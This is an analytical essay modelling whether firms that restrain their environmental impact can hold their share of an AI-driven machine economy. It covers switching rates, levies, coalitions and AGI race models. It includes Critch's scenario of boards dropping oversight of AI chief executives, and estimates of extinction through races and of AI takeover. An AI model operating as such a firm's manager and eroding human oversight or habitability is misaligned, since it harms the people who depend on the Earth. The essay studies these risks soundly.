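Part of Critch's answer was that groups with simple, shared aims cooperate better, an idea from the computer scientist Wei Dai. For example, a laboratory might share its research freely with a company that has the same values but charge one that does not. Christiano replied that the firms in the Production Web do not share values in this way, because each wants profit for itself. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them. Critch answered that two automated monopolies could still agree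 to charge each other less if both gained, since they would be faster and more creative negotiators. That is possible, but it favors good negotiators whether or not they care about people.

In the case of habitability, cheap fossil fuels are a better answer to Christiano's question than Critch's, because they could put unrestrained firms ahead before any copying started. Where restraint costs only 1%, the advantage of giving it up is too small to see in a rival's results. But a firm does not need a successful rival to copy, because it can see from its own accounts what it would save.

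Critch described how a well-meaning company might give up oversight of its AI. A board appoints an AI chief executive and meets it regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even after the AI has warned that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. Boards at other companies do the same, and each wishes the others would stop, but none can arrange it. The boards act because they expect to lose business otherwise, although no company in this account has lost much.

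Restraint can also fade without any firm openly abandoning it. If every restrained firm cuts the fraction of output it spends on habitability by 1% a year, a restraint cost of 1% falls to 0.37% after a century. The firms still count as restrained and lose share more slowly than before, but they do just over a third as much for habitability per unit of output.

The other half of Critch's argument concerns investment in unrestrained firms, which separates who owns capital from how firms use it. Suppose that restrained and unrestrained owners each have half of all capital, and the restrained owners move half of theirs into unrestrained firms to earn more. They still own 50% of the economy, but restrained firms now run only 25% of it. Christiano could point out that these owners keep their influence and can spend the profits on habitability later, but in the meantime their money funds the damage.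 One reader of Critch's story noted that a company can raise the value of its shares by poisoning its shareholders.

### Adding a switching rate

A small addition to the replicator equation allows firms to change policy. Let x be the restrained firms' share of capital and g the growth gap. Each year, a fraction m of restrained capital switches to having no restraint, and a fraction n of unrestrained capital switches the other way. Then

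dx/dt = −g x(1 − x) − m x + n(1 − x)

The first term is the same loss from slower growth as before. The other two represent capital moving from one group to the other without anyone building or scrapping a machine.

Suppose that the growth penalty is 1% and the unrestrained firms double every year, so that g is 0.69 percentage points a year. If 1% of restrained capital switches away each year and none switches back, the restrained firms at first lose 0.17 points of share a year to slower growth and 0.5 points to switching. These are their shares from an equal start:

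| Years passed | 1% growth penalty only | 1% yearly switching only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.3% | 45.2% | 43.6% |
| 50 | 41.4% | 30.3% | 24.3% |
| 100 | 33.3% | 18.4% | 11.0% |

A switching rate of 1% a year is low, since the average restrained firm would keep its policy for a century. Yet it reduces restrained firms' share more than the growth penalty does at every point in the table.

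One-way switching takes more share than slower growth does whenever the switching rate, m, is greater than the gap in growth rates, g. With a 1% penalty, the switching rate must exceed 0.69% a year if the unrestrained firms double annually, 0.023% if they double every 30 years, and 18% if they double every two weeks. Copying therefore matters most, relative to growth, while the economy is still growing fairly slowly. It could stay important later if AI managers changed their firms' policies as quickly as they built factories.

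In the model, firms give up restraint at the same rate however many others have done so. If they instead do so only after meeting an unrestrained firm, the loss from switching becomes m x(1 − x), and m adds to the growth gap. With the same numbers, the odds halve every 41 years instead of every 100. The main difference is at the start, when there are hardly any unrestrained firms to copy. If 99% of capital is restrained, switching at a constant rate of 1% removes almost one percentage point of share in the first year, while copying removes a hundredth of a point. Critch's argument works only if some firms start unrestrained or drop restraint on their own.

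Firms also differ in how firmly they hold to a policy. Suppose that half of the restrained capital switches away at 2% a year and the other half never does. The average rate at the start is still 1%, but if the growth penalty is zero, the restrained share after a century is 28% instead of 18%, because the uncommitted firms switch first and those that remain are unlikely to follow. A foundation that owned a company and could not legally change its purpose might belong to the group that never switches.

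In this model, the restrained firms' share eventually falls towards zero, however small the growth penalty, unless some capital also switches from unrestrained firms to restrained ones. With such switching, the share settles at the point where new arrivals make up for the losses. If the growth penalty and the switching rate away from restraint both stay at 1%, with annual doublings, the restrained share settles at 6% when 0.1% of unrestrained capital switches to restraint each year, 25% when 0.5% switches, and 42% when 1% does.

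Restrained firms can keep a minority share even if restraint greatly slows their growth. Binder's figure for the growth penalty of using solar power and batteries instead of cheap fossil fuels is 43%. With that penalty and annual doublings, restrained firms would fall from half the economy to less than 3% in twelve years if no firm changed policy. If 1% of each group's capital switched to the other group's policy every year, their share would settle at about 3%. If 10% switched, it would settle at 23%.

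Firms might adopt restraint because of a local disaster, pressure from employees, new owners or a law that bound every firm. The first three would have to keep happening, because restrained firms grow more slowly and so keep losing share. If a single wave of conversions doubled the restrained firms' odds, then with annual doublings their slower growth would erase that gain in 100 years at a 1% penalty, but in a little over two years at a 43% penalty.

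## Running the whole calculation and reading it for habitability

The restrained firms' future share takes six steps to calculate:

1. Divide their starting share by everyone else's to get their odds.
2. Estimate the restraint cost, c, as a fraction of output, and decide how much of it comes out of reinvestment and how much out of dividends.
3. Work out both groups' growth rates, and divide the gap by the unrestrained rate to get the penalty, p. For a change of technology, such as clean energy, compare the two growth rates directly.
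4. Count the doublings left, N, which is the base-2 logarithm of the limit divided by the starting size.
5. Multiply the odds by 2^(−pN). If each group's growth rate rises with its own size, use the formula for accelerating growth instead.
6. Adjust for customers, investors and firms that change policy. Then divide the odds by one plus the odds to get the share, and multiply N by the doubling time, T, to get the years.

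Suppose an AI industry grows from using 0.1 terawatts of power to 1,220 terawatts, which is 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That is 12,200-fold growth, or 13.6 doublings. Restrained and unrestrained firms start with half the industry each. If the restrained firms run on solar power and batteries while their rivals burn depleted fossil fuels, Binder's figures give a penalty of 22%. Since 22% of 13.6 is 3.0, the ratio of the restrained firms' share to their rivals' halves three times, from 1 to 1/8, and the restrained firms end with 11% of the industry.

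| Run | Penalty | Odds at the end | Restrained share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% cost, paid out of dividends | 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 1% cost, taken from reinvestment | 1.1% | 0.90 | 47% |
| Solar and batteries, rivals on depleted fossil fuels | 22% | 0.13 | 11% |
| Solar and batteries, rivals on cheap fossil fuels | 43% | 0.017 | 2% |
| 1% cost, accelerating growth that depends only on a group's own size | 1.1% at first | 0.007 | 0.7% |

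Unrestrained firms that grow from half the industry to nearly all of it double almost 14.6 times, which would lower the restrained firms' 11% to 10%. If the restrained firms used nuclear power instead of solar and batteries, they would end up with 21% against rivals using depleted fossil fuels and 3% against rivals using cheap ones.

The last two rows are the least likely to describe the whole period. The final row assumes that a group's growth rate doubles each time the group doubles in size, and that neither group gains anything from the other's progress. The second assumption is hard to believe of firms that share suppliers. The row above it assumes that cheap fuel never runs short and solar power never improves. If the 43% penalty instead disappeared once the industry used as much energy as the whole world does now, it would apply for 7.6 doublings, and the restrained firms would end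 with a 9% share.

### Which inputs matter most

The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time from the second run above. That run assumes steady growth, annual doublings and no firm changing policy, and it leaves the restrained firms with 47%.

| Input | Share after a milder change | Share after a larger change |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | 29%, if a tenth of payouts go to the higher earner | 0.4%, if all payouts do |
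| Shape of growth | 43%, if the growth rate doubles every five doublings | 0.7%, if it doubles every doubling |
| Restraint cost | 11%, for solar and batteries against depleted fuels | 2%, against cheap fuels |
| Starting share | 37%, from a start of 40% | 9%, from a start of 10% |
| Copying | 41%, if 1% of restrained capital drops restraint each year | 13%, if 10% does |
| Reinvestment and wear | 38%, if the penalty on a 1% cost is 5% | 28%, if it is 10% |
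| Doublings left | 46%, for the 20 that use all the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 40%, for the 52 that use the Sun's whole output |
| Doubling time | 47%, at two years | 47%, at 30 years |

*In the investor row, firms pay out half of what they could reinvest, and the owners spread any money that does not chase returns in proportion to firms' size.*

Investors come first because a 1% difference in returns can lead them to move much more than 1% of their money. That result holds only if firms depend heavily on outside finance and their owners don't care how the firms behave. The clean-energy penalty requires neither condition, so it is the more reliable reason to expect a large loss.

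The doubling time comes last because it changes only how long the 13.6 doublings take, unless something else happens at a fixed rate per year. For example, if 1% of restrained capital becomes unrestrained each year, the restrained firms end with a 41% share if each doubling takes one year and about 1% if each takes 30 years.

Changing one input at a time makes the number of doublings look less important than it is. With a penalty of 22%, the restrained firms' share is 29% after six doublings, 11% after 13.6 and 0.04% after 52. A large penalty that firms expect to end soon can therefore be less dangerous than a moderate one that lasts.

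### Why a large share does not protect the Earth

Land, air and climate respond to how much the unrestrained firms do in total, whatever fraction of the economy they make up. If they start at size U₀ and cause unacceptable damage at size D, they get there after

log₂(D / U₀) doublings

This formula does not depend on the restrained firms. Even if they held half the economy permanently, as in the first run, the unrestrained firms would cause the damage after the same number of doublings as in the run where the restrained firms end up with 2%.

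With nuclear or fossil power, 1,220 terawatts is roughly where waste heat alone becomes a very serious problem. These are the doublings that unrestrained firms need to reach it on their own, if the whole AI industry starts at 0.1 terawatts:

| Restrained share at the start | Unrestrained firms' starting power | Doublings to 1,220 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 terawatts | 14.6 |
| 90% | 0.01 terawatts | 16.9 |
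| 99% | 0.001 terawatts | 20.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.0001 terawatts | 23.5 |

Raising the restrained firms' starting share from 50% to 90% delays the damage by only 2.3 doublings. The delay is a little over two years if the unrestrained firms double annually, and about a month if they double every two weeks. It would be 70 years in an economy that doubled every 30 years, which is one reason a large majority of restrained firms seems more reassuring today than it would be in a machine economy.

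Greenhouse gases would become a problem much sooner than heat. Unrestrained firms that ran on fossil fuels and started at 0.05 terawatts would need only 8.6 doublings to use 20 terawatts, as much as the world now uses from all sources. Starting at 0.01 terawatts would again add 2.3 doublings.

Restrained firms with a large share of the economy can afford to repair some of the damage that other firms cause. Suppose cleaning up after the unrestrained firms costs a tenth as much as those firms produce. Restrained firms with 90% of the economy could do it for 1.1% of their own output. With half the economy they would have to spend 10%, and with a tenth of it 90%. But paying for the cleanup would slow their growth while their rivals paid nothing, so their share would shrink and the cleanup would take a growing fraction of their output. Some damage is also beyond repair at any price. Nobody can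 cheaply remove the heat from a thousand terawatts of reactors, or bring back a species whose habitat is under a factory.

Restrained firms could also buy the land and energy their rivals need and refuse to sell. This would work if courts and police protected that property, because it would limit the rivals in a way that growing alongside them does not.

### A levy that closes the growth gap

Like a tax on unrestrained firms' capital, a levy on their output equal to the restraint cost can stop restrained firms from losing share. In the machine economy with 10% wear, a 1% levy lowers the unrestrained firms' growth from 0.90 to 0.89 a year, the same rate as the restrained firms.

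Such a levy hardly protects the Earth if firms simply pay it. Unrestrained firms that start at 0.05 terawatts and grow at 0.90 a year reach 1,220 terawatts in 11.2 years. If they grow at 0.89 a year, they reach that level about six and a half weeks later.

Firms might change their behaviour in response to a levy. At exactly 1%, restraint costs a firm as much as the levy does. At 1.1%, even a firm that cares only about growth does better by protecting habitability, as long as the authorities can tell whether it has. Such a levy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes firms pay for the harm they cause others. The levy would have to keep rising if pollution control got more expensive as the economy grew.

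The levy needed for clean energy would be far larger, at about 43% of the output that firms burning cheap fossil fuels could have reinvested. A levy that large would at least allow more time, because the AI industry would take 21 years instead of 12 to grow 12,200-fold. The levy could fall to 22% as oil and gas ran down, and to zero once solar power grew as fast as fossil power. A ban on burning coal, oil and gas would have the same effect without requiring anyone to calculate a rate.

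How the government spends the money also matters. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a regulator that helps competing AI developers share resources, taxes them according to how much faster this makes them, and spends the revenue on research into keeping AI under control. Kapelko proves that the incentive to race into a catastrophe then disappears within a finite time, but only if the research does not also make AI more capable. If it does, giving the regulator more resources does not solve the problem. An environmental levy has a similar weakness, because using the revenue to subsidise new factories for everyone could speed up the growth that caused the damage.

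### Whether large states could impose common rules

Only governments can levy taxes or ban fuels, so the next question is whether enough of them would. Shulman argued that they would in a 2021 reply to Critch, and began with how concentrated power is. In a world economy of more than $130 trillion a year, the United States produced over $20 trillion, the United States with its NATO allies and Japan over $40 trillion, and China over $14 trillion. AI and computer chips were even more concentrated. These states already regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

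Shulman argues that these governments, warned by honest AI advisers, could reach an agreement because they are few enough to bargain with each other and rich enough to accept a large cost and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman expects them to treat the danger more like nuclear war than climate change, because their own leaders would be among the dead. The argument fails if AI lets small firms and countries match the great powers before those powers can stop them.

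It is stronger for sudden disasters than for the slow loss of habitability. Depleted soil and rising temperatures are much more like climate change than a missile launch, and governments have handled climate change badly. A machine economy might make the danger easier to see by compressing it into a decade, but that would also leave only a decade to negotiate.

Critch replied that there was at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom this century, each gradually giving up control of its technology and the safety of its economic activity until they unintentionally caused human extinction. Critch put the chance of a single AI or group taking over the world at about 3% at most. Both estimates were well below what Critch would have given three years earlier, because computer scientists had begun to discuss the dangers more openly and governments had begun to press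 for regulation.

Shulman did not give a number in return. He agreed that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought they probably would not. He found it hard to imagine company boards competing to the point of human extinction while their own AI systems, and their governments', told them the truth. The boards in Critch's account cannot simply agree to slow down, partly because competitors who agree to produce less may be breaking antitrust law. Another reader asked why the AI chief executives, if they were as capable and loyal as Critch describes, would not design an agreement themselves and take it to the other companies.

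Shulman and Critch disagree less than they seem to. A 10% chance of failure is compatible with believing that governments will probably succeed, and both think success depends on rules that bind everyone. Binder raises the harder objection about habitability.

### Someone would say yes

Binder concludes that stopping an industrial explosion entirely would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighbouring one. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both gave it up, they would also have to stop the rest of the world from buying or building robots, and every government would remain tempted, since a country with robots would soon far outgrow one without. Binder expects that "someone would say yes." Forethought adds reasons for building robots that are easier to sympathise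 with, such as using cheap physical labour to relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the comforts of the very rich.

This argument applies to giving up automation, which sacrifices nearly all of a country's potential growth. Keeping the Earth habitable costs much less, so a country gains less by defecting. Suppose two countries start out equal and one defects from a common rule. After five years, a country that grows at 0.79 a year is about 45 times as large as one that has stayed with today's 3% growth, and 5.5 times as large as one that has expanded on solar power and batteries. If the rule costs 1% of output in a machine economy that reinvests everything, the defector ends up only 5% larger.

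A rule that costs 1% might therefore last, as many international standards do, because few governments would risk sanctions for an extra 5%. A ban on fossil fuels would be very hard to maintain while the fuels were cheap. Research that lowered the cost of storage or nuclear plants would make the ban easier to enforce by reducing the gain from breaking it.

Binder's argument applies fully to a limit on total size. Countries that stop at the heat limit can't grow any further on Earth, while a country that ignores the limit can keep doubling and overtake them. At that point, the reward for defecting is as large as the reward for automating was in the first place.

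### Why firms in a race may want rules for everyone

The companies might support common rules even while they race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work at the University of Chicago and Polborn at Vanderbilt.

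Each firm in the model divides scarce resources between speed, which makes it more likely to achieve AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every firm, including those that lose the race. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they still race, although they expect the result to be worse than nothing.

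A made-up example shows how that can be rational. Three firms compete for a prize worth 100, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 150. If they race, AGI has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, whether or not any one firm takes part. Even a firm certain of winning would expect to lose 25. With a one-in-three chance of winning, a firm that races expects to lose 58, but a firm that drops out expects to lose 75, so all three race. If a rule bound all of them and cut the risk to 10%, each firm would expect to gain 15. Each should therefore vote for the rule, even though it would not slow down alone.

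In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Bueno de Mesquita concludes that firms that call for regulation of their whole industry may be acting out of self-interest, because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. According to the same account, restricting computing power does not always help, because where there are few competitors, firms spend some of any additional resources on safety, which can make development safer. A cautious government project could also help by making private rivals more careful, according to the study.

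The model's incentives apply only partly to habitability. A firm that pollutes also bears a small fraction of the damage and keeps all of the profit, so it has the same reason to prefer a rule for all firms over restraining itself alone. But the model's firms lose everything in a catastrophe, whereas Critch's automated companies need neither farmland nor oxygen. They would have no reason to vote to protect either unless their owners were people who needed them.

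The models disagree about how much one firm can achieve by slowing down first. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that they slow down only part of the way, so one lab's restraint does much less than a common rule. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on computing power for research, they take 69 months, and the risk is 4%. These numbers are illustrative and are not forecasts.

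Gan also separates the reasons for racing. At the speed the labs choose, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. Impatience for profits and indifference to harming others would explain why a lab refused a delay that reduced the hazard by up to about 0.0075 a month. Almost all of the remaining pressure comes from fear of losing the lead. If so, a levy that only makes firms pay for damage would be too weak, because a firm might pay it to stay ahead.

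Gan also finds that requiring every lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, far less than the common limit on research does. Similarly, requiring every firm to spend 1% on the environment keeps competition fair but, unlike a limit on growth, does not stop growth from passing a physical threshold.

The agreement that AI companies have signed is the weaker kind. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Gan notes that it has no penalties and no limit on speed, and predicts that it will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from going faster as it did before.

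Waiting for the danger to become obvious may be a mistake. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop a technology while safety measures improve at a steady pace. One possible outcome is that evenly matched firms pause when they are slightly beyond what is safe and race when they are far beyond it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Neither model is about the environment, but both give reason to doubt that firms will restrain themselves once the damage is bad enough.

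### How much of the economy enforcers need, and for how long

The share of the economy needed to enforce a rule depends on how it is enforced. A government can tax firms on its own territory whatever their size, and a few countries that control the supply of advanced chips could impose conditions on buyers who together produce much more than they do. To coerce a country that refuses, enforcers would probably need to outproduce it. Suppose they need more than half of the economy and bear the whole restraint cost until the rule takes effect. The table shows how many times their rivals can double before the enforcers' share falls to 50%.

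| Run | Enforcers start with 60% | Enforcers start with 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost paid out of dividends | No limit | No limit |
| 1% cost taken from reinvestment | 53 | 285 |
| Solar and batteries, rivals on depleted fuels | 2.7 | 14.4 |
| Solar and batteries, rivals on cheap fuels | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| 1% cost, accelerating growth that depends on own size | No limit | No limit |

With a 1% cost, even a 60% majority lasts for more doublings of the economy than it takes to use the Sun's whole output. If the majority uses clean energy while its competitors use cheap fossil fuels, it lasts just over a year at Binder's growth rates, which is less time than most treaties take to negotiate. Starting with 90% would extend that to about six and a half years.

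Accelerating growth was the worst of the five runs when the groups started equal, but here the enforcers' early lead outweighs the penalty. Even with a 43% penalty, enforcers who started with more than 64% of the economy would outgrow everyone else. Self-contained growth therefore helps a restrained group if it starts with a large enough majority, but is dangerous for one that starts in the minority.

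Investment across borders could end a majority much faster than slower growth would. If firms paid out half of what they could reinvest, and all of it went to whichever firms earned more, enforcers with 90% of the economy and a restraint cost of only 1% would lose their majority in a little over a year. A coalition that wanted to keep its lead would have to stop its own citizens from investing in the countries it was trying to restrain.

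Shulman's coalition would keep its lead for longer if the countries outside it did not act together. In his figures, the United States, its allies and China produced at least $54 trillion between them. If the coalition grew 43% more slowly than a country that started with $1 trillion and burned cheap fossil fuels, that country would need 13.4 doublings to catch up. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If the coalition automated two years before the defector, the defector would need nearly five more doublings to catch up.

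Enforcement also does not have to be perfect at first. If a rule stopped all but a thousandth of unrestrained growth, the damage would come ten doublings later. By then, a defector that began at a thousandth of the coalition's size would have grown to about a fiftieth of it, even with the 43% penalty against the coalition. At Binder's growth rates, the coalition would have about nine years to negotiate with the defector, pay it or force it to stop, and would be far stronger throughout.

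The coalition has that margin only while it is growing. If it reached the heat limit first and stopped expanding, a defector one-fiftieth its size would match it in fewer than six doublings, which Binder's fossil-fuelled economy could complete in about five years.
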